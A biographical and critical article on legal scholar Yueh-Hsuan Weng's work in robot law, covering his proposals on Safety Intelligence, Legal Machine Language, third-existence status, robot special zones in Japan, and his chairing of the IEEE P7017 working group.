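# Yueh-Hsuan Weng: career and work in robot law

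## How did Yueh-Hsuan Weng come to work on robots and the law?

Yueh-Hsuan Weng (翁岳暄) is a legal scholar who studies how law and design can keep people safe around robots. According to Tohoku University's *Details of the Researcher*, he is an associate professor at two Japanese universities, at Kyushu University's Institute for Advanced Study since December 2023 and at Tohoku University's Frontier Research Institute for Interdisciplinary Sciences (FRIS) since March 2024.

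Weng's field is robot law, the study of how legal rules apply, or should apply, to robots and to the people who make, own and meet them. A typical question is who owes compensation when a robot in a nursing home injures a resident. Robot law draws on human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots behave towards each other and how to design that contact, because nobody can write a sensible rule for a kitchen robot without knowing how people use one. From the start, Weng has written about human-robot coexistence, in which robots work among people in homes, streets and hospitals instead of behind factory fences.

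### Why factory rules do not carry over

In 1981 Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker at a Kawasaki plant, entered a restricted safety zone to do maintenance on a robot and failed to switch it off completely. Its hydraulic arm pushed him into the machinery alongside and killed him. *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (2009), a feature on the science news site PhysOrg about one of Weng's first papers, opens with the accident. The restricted zone was meant to keep people out of the robot's space while it had power, which was a simple policy and a sound one for a factory. Weng calls this policy human-robot segregation. Under it the robot needs no judgement, because it repeats the same movements in a space that engineers have arranged around it.

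The policy is of little use without the fence. A robot that helps an elderly person out of a chair has to touch that person, so a rule that cuts the power whenever someone comes close would stop the robot from doing its job. Its designers also cannot arrange the surroundings in advance, because residents move the furniture, visitors turn up, and people give instructions they only half mean. Responsibility for an accident is also harder to assign, and the PhysOrg feature listed the designer, the manufacturer, the user and even the robot itself as possibly sharing it. FRIS (2025) adds privacy to safety as a legal concern, now that robots are changing from tools into something closer to partners.

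Formal standards followed slowly. ISO 13482, a safety standard for service robots, was still new when Weng and two co-authors published an article on it in 2015 (the date given by Tohoku University).

In a December 2017 interview with FRIS, Weng attributed the whole difference between industrial robots and newer ones to their "contact level" with humans. Industrial robots date back to the company Unimation in 1956, he pointed out, but robots' closeness to people was new. He concluded that engineers have to think about ethical, legal and social issues while they design, and that social scientists have to re-examine rules that assume robots and people are kept apart.

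Weng's early papers and doctoral thesis were about the unpredictability of machines that operate close to people. Ordinary product rules can handle lifts and automatic doors, which also deal with people all day. A machine close to people is a harder case when nobody can fully list beforehand how it will behave.

### From law school to computer science

Weng dates his interest to 2004, when he made two short study visits. He encountered fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be true to a degree, at UC Berkeley, and humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. Fuzzy logic can give the statement that a man of 178 centimetres is tall a truth value of, say, 0.6, whereas classical logic must count him as either tall or not tall. Weng told FRIS that both amazed him, that he began to think about applying them to law, and that he resolved on those trips to become a researcher in the field. He was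 recalling this thirteen years later and probably tidied the story, but Tohoku University lists him as joining the Robotics Society of Japan in 2004, which supports the date.

Weng remembered a "huge gap" between engineering and law faculties. Engineers were practical about research on AI and law, while law schools were cautious, and "for some this field of research is even taboo." He concluded that he could not do interdisciplinary work in law school and moved to the Department of Computer Science at National Chiao Tung University in Hsinchu, Taiwan, for a master's degree. His public profiles do not name the university where he first studied law or list a degree from it.

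His adviser at Chiao Tung was Chuen-Tsai Sun, who had earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. Weng considered this lucky. Sun was a computer scientist from the same school of thought that had caught Weng's attention in 2004, and he was willing to publish on legal questions. Weng wrote his first papers on robot safety with Sun and a third author, Chien-Hsun Chen. The earliest appeared in June 2007 at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, held at Stanford Law School, according to a publication list on the website of Italy's National Research Council (CNR).

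Few records cover the next two years. The PhysOrg feature of June 2009 describes Weng as a former member of staff at the Conscription Agency of Taiwan's Ministry of the Interior. Tohoku University's record doesn't list the agency among his posts, but it does list a talk on "Internet Ethics and Law" in August 2008 for "NCA Information Security Education". The initials match the National Conscription Agency, so he was probably training its staff. By June 2009 he was in Japan, "visiting at Yoshida, Kyoto". Yoshida is the district around Kyoto University's main campus, but the feature doesn't name a host institution, and Tohoku's record doesn't mention the visit.

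Government forecasts gave the subject some urgency at the time. Japan and South Korea were preparing for a society in which humans and robots would coexist, which they expected before 2030. South Korea also predicted a robot in every home by 2020, which did not happen. Weng told PhysOrg that the hardest part would be balancing human-robot interaction, meaning the development of the technology, with "social system design", meaning the legal framework around it. He used the latter phrase in the titles of his talks over the next decade.

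### Peking University

Weng returned to a law faculty through research on the internet. From October 2010 to June 2014 he was Yahoo! Research Fellow at Peking University's School of Law, though other profiles, including Robohub's *Yueh-Hsuan Weng*, call the post "Research Associate". He held two Yahoo! grants for work on the internet and society. According to researchmap's *翁 岳暄*, an entry in a Japanese database of researchers, they came from the university's internet law centre. The first, in 2010–2011, was for cloud computing and the network society, and the second, in 2012–2013, was for the internet of things and automation.

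Neither title mentions robots, and some of what he published in Beijing, such as an article on service contracts for cloud computing, has nothing to do with them. But internet law and robot law overlapped in networked robots, which get much of their information about their surroundings over the internet. He was speaking about the legal issues of such robots by May 2011. Internet law was perhaps a more respectable subject in a law school than humanoids, and the internet of things gave him a reason to write about both.

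He finished the doctorate in 2014 with a thesis in Chinese on the safety governance of service robots. *人間とロボット共存のためのデザイン中心ガバナンス*, a project summary from Japan's science and technology funding agency (JST), dates the degree to June, the month the fellowship ended.

During the doctorate he also started two initiatives, ROBOLAW.ASIA for the law of AI and robots and CHINA-LII for free access to law. ROBOLAW.ASIA was at Peking University, and its first version was subtitled "Initiative for Robotics, Law & Policy". *Regulation of Unknown* (2016), the University of Hong Kong's notice of a talk by Weng, places CHINA-LII at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *About Yueh-Hsuan Weng*, his profile on the academic hosting site Bepress, describes both initiatives as the first in China in their fields and says that he founded them. The Hong Kong notice more cautiously calls him a "co-founder".

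A legal information institute (LII) puts statutes and court decisions online for free. Many countries have one, and the people who run them speak of a free access to law movement. Weng interviewed four specialists working in Italy, including the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, for an article on why China had no LII (Weng, Sartor and colleagues, 2013, in *Law via the Internet*). If China still had none when the article came out in January 2013, CHINA-LII probably dates from the last year and a half of Weng's doctorate. CHINA-LII belongs to the other half of Weng's training, legal informatics, the study of how computers can store, search and process law.

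ROBOLAW.ASIA lasted longer. Tohoku University lists a second version there and a third at Kyushu, so it has moved with Weng from post to post, and it seems to be more a name for his own projects than an independent institute. The name was useful in 2015 and 2016, when journalists and conference organisers usually gave it as his affiliation.

Despite its similar name, RoboLaw was a separate European Union research project. In *Beyond Asimov*, a WIRED article, Piesing (2013) put its budget at €1.5 million and described a team of roboticists, lawyers and philosophers who were to propose laws and regulations for new robotic technologies. Weng took part from April 2012 to June 2014. The profiles call him a "SEN member" without explaining the initials, so it is hard to judge how much of the work was his. In June 2012 he gave a seminar on the law of networked robots at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa,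 Italy. That month, Peking University's internet law newsletter published his interview with the Italian roboticist Paolo Dario on robots as companions.

### The complaint about China

China lagged behind Europe in this area. In October 2012 the trade publication Robotics Business Review ranked China fifth in a series on the "global race to robot law". Weng told its reporter that China had little interest in legislation and regulation for robots, and that the problem needed urgent attention (Cole, 2012, *The Global Race to Robot Law*). By contrast, Japan's economy ministry had had a Robot Policy Committee since 2004, and South Korea had drawn up a Robot Ethics Charter.

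China's robot market grew by an average of 25% a year between 2005 and 2012 and was already the second largest in the world, according to Glenny (2014), in *Foreign firms tighten their grip on Chinese robotics*. This only partly supports the complaint, because those robots bolted panels onto cars and assembled motherboards, and fencing them off keeps people safe. Weng thought the matter was urgent because of the robots he expected next, and a government that doubted the forecasts for 2030 could reasonably have waited.

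Weng did some of the missing work himself. In 2014 and 2015 he and his co-authors published articles in Chinese on the safety governance of self-driving cars and on the new standard for service robots. From October 2016 to September 2018 he sat on the AI law committee of the China Law Association on Science and Technology. Official interest has since grown considerably. In August 2024 the Beijing city government launched an academy to set rules and standards for AI products and their use in robotics (Jiang, 2024, *Beijing creates AI standards academy as China races ahead*). These standards are still some way short of the legislation Weng was asking for.

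### Waseda, Bologna and Foxconn

In October 2012, the month of the complaint, Weng became a visiting researcher in Atsuo Takanishi's laboratory at Waseda University in Tokyo, where he had first encountered humanoid robots eight years before. He stayed until March 2013 while still a fellow at Peking. The visit was part of his doctoral training, with Takanishi as joint supervisor. Several profiles give the host as Waseda's Humanoid Robotics Institute, but Tohoku University's record lists the Takanishi Laboratory in the Faculty of Science and Engineering.

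Takanishi's group was probably one of the best places for a lawyer interested in robots among people. According to an abstract in Kyushu University's *WENG YUEH HSUAN*, the group tested two-legged robots on public roads in Fukuoka between 2004 and 2007, the first tests of their kind anywhere. The engineers had therefore already run into the legal questions that Weng had been studying in theory, and their experience became the material for a joint paper in 2015.

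Weng was a visiting scholar from February to May 2015 at CIRSFID, a legal informatics centre in the University of Bologna's law faculty. Sartor, whom he had interviewed for the article on China, was by then his regular collaborator on AI and law. While in Italy, Weng gave seminars on the Japanese road tests at CNR in March and at the European University Institute in April.

His next job, from May 2015 to January 2017, was as an executive assistant at Foxconn Technology Group, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Published profiles don't describe his duties, so it is unclear whether the job involved robots. He continued his public work during this period, mostly under other affiliations. In November 2015, Business Insider's *This researcher has an interesting theory for why robots need legal rights* introduced him as a research associate at Peking University, although Tohoku University's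 account has that post ending in 2014. *A European perspective on robot law*, his 2016 interview with Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who chaired the European Parliament's working group on robotics, lists him as co-founder of ROBOLAW.ASIA. He gave a talk titled "Robot Law 1.0: On Social System Design for Artificial Intelligence" at the World Robot Conference in October 2016 and again in Hong Kong on 16 January 2017.

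## What did Weng argue about robot safety between 2007 and 2015?

Weng started from the claim that safety law for factory robots would stop working once robots could adapt to their surroundings. He, Chen and Sun made this claim at the Stanford conference in *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots* (2007). They presented it in full in a sixteen-page journal article, *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009).

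The two papers sorted robots by type of intelligence, a scheme Weng (2017) still used a decade later in *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots*. A robot with action intelligence coordinates sensing and movement, so it can turn its head, cross a room or grip an object. Autonomous intelligence adds pattern recognition, scheduling and planning from experience. Human-based intelligence would include abstract thought. Weng considers action-intelligence machines already well regulated. The papers' "next generation robots" have autonomous intelligence, which may make them excellent at particular tasks but gives them no values of their own for telling right from wrong. Weng based the scheme on a model of the brain as three stacked layers. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned that model, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it.

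### From vague words to unpredictable machines

Lawyers say that words have an "open texture", meaning a clear core of meaning and an uncertain edge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard example is a rule against vehicles in a park. It plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover roller skates or an ambulance on call. Its drafters can't settle every such case in advance because they can't foresee them all. The law still works because a judge can decide the doubtful cases afterwards.

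A robot has to decide what to do immediately, while moving. Weng calls the resulting danger open-texture risk, the risk from a robot's unpredictable interactions in unstructured surroundings.

Suppose a hospital gives a care robot the rule that it must stop anyone who is injuring a patient. The robot enters a room and detects a person with a blade, blood, and a patient who isn't moving. If this is surgery, seizing the surgeon's arm could kill the patient, but if it is a stabbing, doing nothing could. The engineers can add an exception for operating theatres, but they will need another when a doctor has to open someone's airway in a corridor, and its limits will also be uncertain.

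Weng and his co-authors therefore wanted both safety rules and liability rules. Safety rules have to apply before an accident, because compensation does not undo an injury. But if no list of rules can be complete, a robot that complies with all of them will still hurt somebody eventually, so liability rules are also needed to settle who pays. Cars already come under both kinds of law. Weng and his co-authors added a reason to expect the safety rules for robots to stay incomplete however carefully anyone drafts them.

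The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes new technologies, welcomed this point in its reply, *Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk*, but argued that the problem was harder. It gave the example of two men at a lunch counter. One leaves a dime as a tip. The other slides the dime to his own place, so that it looks like his tip, and leaves. He never picked the coin up, he owed no tip, and the waitress still gets her ten cents, yet everyone can see that he stole something. Formal rules leave gaps like this, which people fill with common sense. For a machine, the institute wrote, filling them is "the hard problem of AI itself, not just roboethics."

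If that is right, no legal framework could remove open-texture risk by itself. Either robots would need something like common sense, or the law would have to keep them out of situations that require it.

### The case against Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics were the best-known alternative. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Weng, Chen and Sun objected to the Laws on grounds of moral standing, language and enforcement.

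The Laws presuppose a moral agent that can recognise harm and rank its duties. A robot with autonomous intelligence is not such an agent, and Weng and his co-authors doubted that the Laws could ever make it one.

Weng pointed out in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* that people have written law in natural languages for 2,000 years, so a novelist could easily use legal language in his plots. "Harm" and "inaction" are as unclear in borderline cases as any words in a statute, so they would not tell the robot in the hospital room what to do.

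The enforcement objection is that the Laws bind only the robot. Courts can give orders to developers, owners and governments, but Chen told the same publication that the Laws' ambiguity leaves those parties' responsibilities unclear.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, reached a similar verdict when Weng interviewed her for Robohub. In *How do we regulate robo-morality?* (Weng, 2016), she called the Laws computationally impossible to implement, since nobody can know all the consequences of an action, and thought it a mistake to make the robot the responsible party. Most roboticists already shared these doubts in 2009, so the paper's originality lies mainly in the alternative it offered.

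### Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language

Their replacement was Safety Intelligence, a set of built-in restrictions on a robot's AI whose only purpose is safety. This aim is more modest than Asimov's, because the robot only has to be unable to do certain things and does not have to be good or understand why an action is dangerous.

Weng's proposed method for making robots safe was Legal Machine Language, which would put safety rules into a robot's code and reflexes so that it never had to interpret a law written in human language. In *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, Weng, Chen and Sun (2008) proposed that roboticists build a reflex system modelled on living nerves, which would respond to non-verbal information from the robot's sensors and motors. Legal scholars would define the "safety content", meaning what the reflexes should prevent.

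A robot arm that met unexpected resistance could let go before its planning software had worked out what it had hit, much as a person pulls away from a hot pan before deciding to. Because this response doesn't require the robot to interpret language, vague wording can't cause an error.

Chen named two principles behind the design. "Code is Law", a phrase associated with the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, means that software can constrain behaviour as firmly as legislation does. For example, a legal limit on how hard a care robot may grip could be written into its controller so that the owner cannot override it. "Embedded Ethics" means that designers build values into the robot instead of relying on its moral judgement. Chen added that the reflexes were only one level of the framework. The next level covered how people and robots operate together, and the one above that covered legal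 regulation of how people use robots and of the code itself.

The paper outlines a research programme more than a design. It does not specify Legal Machine Language in enough detail for an engineer to build it.

Reflexes also have a problem that a specification would not solve. They suit collisions, where a force sensor supplies most of the information the robot needs. But in the hospital room, the blade, the blood and the motionless patient could produce much the same readings during surgery as during a stabbing. The lawyers who define the safety content would have to decide which readings count as danger, using words like "injure" and "assault". This moves the vagueness from the robot to the people who write its rules, which is some improvement because they have time to think and can consult each other. But they would have to foresee the doubtful cases, and the argument began by assuming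 that nobody can do so.

Weng and his co-authors also assumed that robots could not use human language well enough to follow rules written in it. This was reasonable in 2009 but is now out of date. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, announced in March 2025, take instructions in everyday language. The company's researchers have also gone in almost exactly the direction that Weng and his co-authors advised against, steering robots with "constitutions", lists of safety rules in plain sentences. They credit Asimov with inspiring the idea.

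Language models have not eliminated open texture, since even judges who understand English perfectly well disagree about doubtful cases. But a robot that can take in the surgical gowns, the monitors and a nurse's explanation is more likely to leave the surgeon alone than one with only reflexes. The older proposal still makes sense as a lower layer, for limits on force and speed that should hold regardless of the language model's output. But Weng, Chen and Sun still recommended the full model in *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language* (2019), a new version of the 2008 chapter.

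Weng had another reason for keeping robots away from legal language, and better language models do not weaken it. He told PhysOrg that if robots could interpret human law exactly, people would have to consider giving them legal status and rights, and might end up with robot lawyers and robot judges. Robots might also learn "deceit, hypocrisy, and greed" from humans. He thought it might be better to keep them at a distance from the legal system. This is an argument about what sort of society people should want, but following it would make robots less safe, because a robot lifting a patient needs to understand when the patient says "stop, that hurts."

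### A ban and a new category

Weng and his co-authors supported a ban, possibly permanent, on human-based intelligence in robots out of the same wish for distance. They argued that it would cause too many problems and that nobody needed it, since roboticists had set out to invent useful tools, which do not have to be pseudo-human. According to the PhysOrg feature, a growing number of researchers were leaning toward this view, although most of the field expected human-based intelligence to arrive eventually.

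A ban would have had to define human-based intelligence, but Weng and his co-authors conceded that there was no accepted definition of human intelligence, and so little agreement on what the human-based kind was. A regulator would have had to rely on the kind of vague term they criticize elsewhere in the paper. The claim that nobody needs such robots also looks weak, because the hospital case suggests that a care robot is safer when it understands more of its surroundings. Developers have built the most capable AI as general-purpose software that they can later connect to a robot, so a ban that covered only robots would probably have come too late in the process to stop much.

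Weng and his co-authors borrowed a category for the robots they did want from Shuji Hashimoto, a roboticist at Waseda University. Hashimoto's first existence is living things and his second is non-living things. His third consists of machines that resemble living things in appearance and behaviour but are not self-aware. The law treats robots as second existence, meaning human property. Weng and his co-authors thought a third category would make it simpler to distribute responsibility after an accident.

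Business Insider reported in 2015 that under Weng's scheme a robot's owner, not its manufacturer, would be liable for the robot's wrongdoing, as a pet's owner is for a bite. This rule is simple, but a dog's owner trains the dog, whereas a robot's manufacturer writes its software and may change it overnight. The manufacturer would also have less reason to take care if the owner always paid. Bryson's alternative, in the interview with Weng, needs no new category. The manufacturer is responsible for a robot that fails to meet its advertised specification, and the owner or operator is responsible for improper use.

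The legal status itself is also hard to pin down. In the 2017 article, Weng first describes a third-existence robot as still a legal object, but one with a special status, and later as neither a pure legal object nor a pure legal subject. The first, more modest description is easy to defend, since many countries treat animals as property and still punish cruelty to them. Bryson's warning applies more to the second, more ambitious one. She considers it a moral hazard to give AI an ethical status, because the people who build and operate a machine could then shift the blame onto it.

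Weng kept to these ideas in his later work. *Beyond Robot Ethics* (2010) proposed a legislative consortium for social robotics, and its title suggests that he did not expect ethics codes to be enough. A 2012 paper with Sophie Zhao applied Safety Intelligence to networked robots. CNR lists his 2014 doctoral thesis with the subtitle "On Open-Texture Risk".

### Humanoids on the streets of Fukuoka

Weng's earlier arguments were mostly about robots that did not yet exist. In 2015, Weng, Yusuke Sugahara, Kenji Hashimoto (not the Hashimoto associated with "third existence") and Atsuo Takanishi published a study about real robots. It examined the Tokku, a Japanese special zone where the authorities relax some regulations, in this case so that researchers can test robots in public places.

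Japan set up the first robot zone in 2003 in Fukuoka Prefecture, covering the cities of Fukuoka and Kitakyushu. Takanishi's laboratory ran its road tests with two-legged robots at several places there. Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba later got their own zones.

Laws written without robots in mind turned out to matter a good deal. When Weng summarised the study for Bryson, he listed road traffic, highway traffic, privacy, telecommunications, safety and tax as areas where the zones had shown a strong demand for regulation. A robot that walks along a road is not clearly a vehicle or a pedestrian. Its cameras film passers-by who have not consented, and if its operators control it by radio, they need permission to use the frequency.

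A special zone is a sensible answer to open-texture risk, and more practical than Legal Machine Language. If nobody can list the awkward cases in advance, researchers can put a robot on a real street with some legal protection and record what goes wrong. Weng describes the zone as a "shock buffer" that helps make machines safe, prevent costly litigation and soften ethical disputes before robots go on general sale. But a few years of tests with a few machines will still miss rare accidents.

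Weng concluded that amending existing laws would not be enough, and recommended two new ones. A Robot Safety Governance Act would extend machine safety regulation to the design, manufacture, sale and use of advanced robots. Its norms would be highly technical, like those for new drugs and motor vehicles. A Humanoid Morality Act would define the proper relationship between people and robots, and let the state use coercive power against unethical uses of humanoids and cyborg technology.

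The road tests support the first recommendation much better than the second. They showed where a walking robot conflicts with traffic law, which is a good reason to write technical rules for walking robots, but it is hard to see how they could show that a country needs a morality act. Weng seems to have had doubts himself, because in December 2016 he told Bryson that it was not clear whether robot ethics should be regulated, and asked what she thought. She had not read the study and apparently took it for an opinion survey. She replied that a government can learn from surveys of citizens how readily people will accept a regulation, but not whether it will work.

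Weng also worried about overregulation. As a warning, he usually cited the British Red Flag Laws, in force between 1861 and 1896, which required three people to operate a steam-powered car. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag or a lantern, and the speed limit was between two and four miles an hour. Weng cites researchers who blame these laws for the British car industry falling behind Germany's and France's, although the first steam-powered passenger vehicle was British. His solution was special zones, where a government can learn what to regulate before it regulates everyone.

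### The kicked robot

In September 2015 a drunk 60-year-old man kicked a Pepper, a humanoid robot designed to read human emotions, in a SoftBank shop in Yokosuka, south of Tokyo. The robot, which SoftBank had stationed there to greet customers, moved more slowly afterwards. The police arrested the man, who admitted the damage and said he had disliked a shop clerk's attitude.

Zyga (2015), in *Incident of drunk man kicking humanoid robot raises legal questions*, asked Weng how the law could deal with the man who kicked the robot. Weng said prosecutors could not use Article 204 of the Japanese Penal Code, on injury, because it protects only humans. They could charge the man under Article 261, for damaging property, or Article 234-2, for obstructing a business by damaging a computer. SoftBank could also sue him for its losses under Article 709 of the Civil Code.

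Weng thought the right charge lay somewhere between property damage and injury. He told Zyga that the law's failure to recognise any injury "violates our common sense" about such robots, and that current laws do not help people "to project their empathy" when they deal with humanoids. An attack on a cash machine or a car would have had far less moral impact. He cited the case as a reason for third-existence status and for the Humanoid Morality Act.

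By his own account, though, existing law already provided two criminal charges and a claim for damages. It had no charge that expressed people's feeling that kicking Pepper is worse than kicking a cash machine. Whether this gap justifies a new offence depends on what follows from that feeling.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the best argument for Weng's side. He told Love in *A drunk man's assault on a robot raises unusual legal issues* that legal protection for humanoids would be based on the way people "project life onto these things", rather than on anything the robot does, and that someone who kicks a dog might also abuse people.

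Love supported this with a 2012 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Kahn had 90 children spend time with a humanoid called Robovie. When researchers questioned the children straight afterwards, 79% said that Robovie was intelligent, 64% that it could be sad and 60% that it had feelings. This is good evidence that children see a humanoid as more than an object, but the argument also needs evidence that people who mistreat robots go on to mistreat people. Neither the experiment nor the shop incident provides it. Love took the man to be angry at the robot's own attitude, as if he saw it as a person, but according to the police he was angry at a human clerk and took it out on the equipment.

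Bryson had noticed the same tendency as a doctoral student at MIT, where people felt moral obligations to a humanoid that did not work and was, as she put it, "just a bunch of motors welded together". Weng wanted the law to follow this feeling, whereas Bryson concluded that people are confused about where ethical obligations come from and that designers should build robots to which nobody owes anything.

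Business Insider raised a related objection, asking Weng why anyone should protect a machine that cannot know it has been kicked. He replied that robots would remain "objects of law" for the foreseeable future, even without thoughts or feelings, and that protecting them was necessary for safety as they became part of daily life. He said the incident had not surprised him, because people in Shanghai and Yokohama had called the first steam locomotives monsters and mistreated them too. The comparison does little to support his argument, since locomotives became ordinary without any special legal status.

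Gurvinder Virk, who had chaired the committee behind the ISO 13482 safety standard and written about it with Weng, thought specific rules for robots were less urgent. Virk told Business Insider that it was perhaps fine to treat robots like "any other product" for the moment, and that more specific rules might be necessary once they became much more autonomous.

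## Which posts and public roles has Weng held since 2017?

Weng left Foxconn in January 2017 and has worked at Japanese universities since. That March he became an assistant professor at FRIS, Tohoku University's interdisciplinary institute in Sendai, and he stayed until November 2023.

### A lawyer among roboticists

FRIS can assign its assistant professors to other departments at the university, and it assigned Weng to the Graduate School of Engineering. According to Tohoku University, he was also an adjunct assistant professor of robotics there for the whole period. His mentor was Yasuhisa Hirata, a roboticist who works on machines that help people stand up and walk.

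Weng told FRIS that working with Hirata had broadened his knowledge of the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of robots and given him new ideas. He had spent only six months in the laboratory at Waseda, but he had nearly seven years at Tohoku, which was long enough to plan studies with the engineers.

His one reservation was that only one of FRIS's six research groups, his own Human and Society group, was for people from outside science and engineering. He called the imbalance "a potential concern" and suggested that the institute encourage more projects centred on social science.

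The research plan in his FRIS profile was based directly on his earlier papers and centred on third-existence status and special zones. He lectured on "Robot Law 1.0" and social system design until late 2018, but by December 2020 he was speaking about "design-centered" governance, which starts with the robot instead of the legal framework around it. This approach relies on ethical design, which means building protections such as privacy notices and consent into a robot's form and behaviour, alongside or before legislation. Daily contact with engineers probably contributed to this change in emphasis.

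### Kyushu University

In December 2023 Weng became an associate professor at Kyushu University's Institute for Advanced Study. The university is in Fukuoka, where the humanoid road tests took place. It lists his post under its Inamori Frontier Program, which appears to be a well-paid scheme for young researchers. Weng's list of press coverage includes a January 2024 headline, attributed to the *Nikkei* on researchmap, about Kyushu paying young researchers more than ¥10 million a year to strengthen its research.

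He returned to Tohoku in March 2024 as an associate professor on a cross-appointment, in which two institutions employ the same researcher and agree on how to divide the working time. His profiles don't give the split. Sendai is about 1,000 kilometres from Fukuoka, so the second post is mainly useful for continuing his work with Hirata, with whom he still shares grants. Since April 2024 he has also been a faculty affiliate of Q-AOS, Kyushu's institute for Asian and Oceanian studies.

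### Visiting posts

Weng has held seven shorter or part-time posts alongside these jobs. The dates, titles and activities below come from Tohoku University's record, which lists the activities separately from the posts.

| Dates | Host | Post | Related activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | University of Hong Kong, Faculty of Law | Visiting assistant professor | Introductory course on AI and law |
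| September 2018 to August 2021 | Stanford Law School | Fellow, Transatlantic Technology Law Forum | Comparison of EU and US data protection law for healthcare robots |
| May 2019 to March 2026 | RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project | Visiting scientist | Talk at RIKEN's AI and Culture seminar, July 2019 |
| September to October 2025 | National Taiwan University, Research Center for Digital Humanities | Visiting scholar | Talk on ethical design at a symposium on robots and older people's wellbeing |
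| April to May 2026 | National Taiwan University, College of Social Sciences | Visiting associate professor | Course on AI ethics and law from the perspective of HRI |
| April to September 2026 | University of Tokyo, Graduate School of Engineering | Part-time lecturer | Special lecture course in precision engineering |
| July to September 2026 | National Taiwan University, Research Center for Digital Humanities | International young visiting scholar | Lectures on emotional AI and on regulatory sandboxes |

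The Stanford fellowship had the clearest research purpose, which was the transatlantic comparison. Weng held it while employed full-time in Sendai, so he probably did much of the work from Japan. The fellowship overlapped with a grant from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (April 2019 to March 2021) on data protection in human-robot interaction. The project it funded combined a review of the theory with experiments to study how a robot's having a body affects privacy rules written for data.

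Weng's post at RIKEN, Japan's national institute for natural science, was the longest of the seven but is the hardest to assess, because his public record includes little under RIKEN's name beyond the one seminar.

Weng's three Taiwanese appointments came within a year of each other, but his connection with National Taiwan University began much earlier. He spoke at a symposium it held jointly with Tohoku University in December 2017, and from 2021 he gave guest lectures in its courses on social robotics and on AI and psychology.

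### IEEE P7017

Weng joined the IEEE in 2017. The IEEE is the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, and it publishes technical standards through its Standards Association (IEEE SA). He sat on a committee of the IEEE's Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems until March 2019, and he contributed to two editions of the initiative's guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*.

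His own standards project grew out of Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme. One of its goals is to develop, by 2050, robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people. From December 2020 to December 2021, Weng ran a Moonshot project on the ELSI of healthcare robots that read a patient's psychological state and respond to it. He told IEEE in February 2025 that Hirata and Toshio Fukuda, a former IEEE president who directed that part of Moonshot, had encouraged him to go further. In August 2021 he became chair of an IEEE study group called ETHICALBOTS. IEEE SA approved the resulting project, P7017, on 3 December 2022, and Weng chaired its working group from that month until March 2026.

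P7017 was to be a recommended practice, a type of IEEE document that advises developers but doesn't set mandatory requirements. Its subject is "compliance by design", which means building a robot to meet legal and ethical rules from the outset. It focuses on socially assistive robots, which help people largely through conversation and company. The project's official page, IEEE SA's *Recommended Practice for Design-Centered Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) and Governance*, lists six topics, including ways to measure people's behaviour around robots, a comparison of design methods, and techniques for modelling legal rules. The working group was also to assess the risks of relying on compliance by design.

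For example, the law may require consent for a family robot to record speech, but a visitor who never sees the privacy notice can't give it. Developers could try a spoken notice, a light and a gesture, measure how many visitors understand each one, and build in the one that works best. Like the older proposal, Legal Machine Language, this approach puts legal rules into the machine, but it has the advantage that developers can discover from tests with real people that they have misjudged a rule. They would still have to decide what counts as understanding, so the vagueness remains.

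Weng presents the project as an answer to the "AI Pacing Problem", the gap between fast technology and slow legislation. In the IEEE interview he described three responses: the EU's AI Act, with its risk categories and harmonised standards, Japan's voluntary guidelines, and design-centred governance. These overlap, because an IEEE recommended practice is itself a voluntary guideline and the EU also relies on technical standards. Weng mostly adds detail. A good recommended practice might help an engineer choose between a light and a spoken notice, which a principle such as "respect privacy" doesn't do.

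In early 2025 the working group had voting members from Japan, the United States, India, Britain, Malaysia and Brazil, and non-voting members from eleven countries. Weng said scheduling meetings across so many time zones had become an unexpected problem. Tohoku University's record lists 22 participants, including Weng and an IEEE programme manager. At least six of the others have been his co-authors, among them the roboticist Mizuki Takeda and Gabriele Trovato, who studies robots for religious use. Such a group can work together easily, but a standard also needs manufacturers willing to follow it. The list doesn't show how many members came from industry.

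Tohoku University's *Invitation to Join IEEE's New AI Ethics Standardization Working Group* said the standard would be enacted in 2026. IEEE SA's *Call for Participation* announced a kick-off meeting for May. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #65 Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that Weng presented the group's objectives for the next year to its parent committee in April 2024. The objectives covered privacy, animal-shaped robots, robots for religious use and indoor traffic rules. Weng also presented a "Living Lab" for testing social robots and developing methods for empirical work on robot ethics.

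By February 2025 the subgroups had changed to cover privacy-sensitive, anthropomorphic and healthcare robots. The group was still compiling a glossary, writing use cases and "organizing thoughts on future direction". It had set up the Living Lab and a database of ethical designs at Kyushu, but progress was slow for a project due in 2026.

IEEE SA had not published P7017 as a standard by late September 2026. Its lists of decisions for March, May and June to September show neither publication nor withdrawal of P7017. After Weng's term as chair ended, the project page still listed P7017 as active but named no chair. His public record gives the date his term ended but not the reason.

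P7017's approval is also about to run out. IEEE SA (2025) gave projects approved in February 2025 until December 2029, and by the same rule P7017's approval would end in December 2026. IEEE SA's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) lists extension requests for four other projects from the same parent committee, on subjects such as the metaverse and neurotechnology, but none for P7017. A later request is possible, but without one the project will probably lapse.

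P7017 has already taken longer than the EU's AI Act, although the project was meant to move faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the Act, which covers 27 countries, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Legislators have paid staff, however, while the SSIT committee and its working groups had no budget allocation in 2024.

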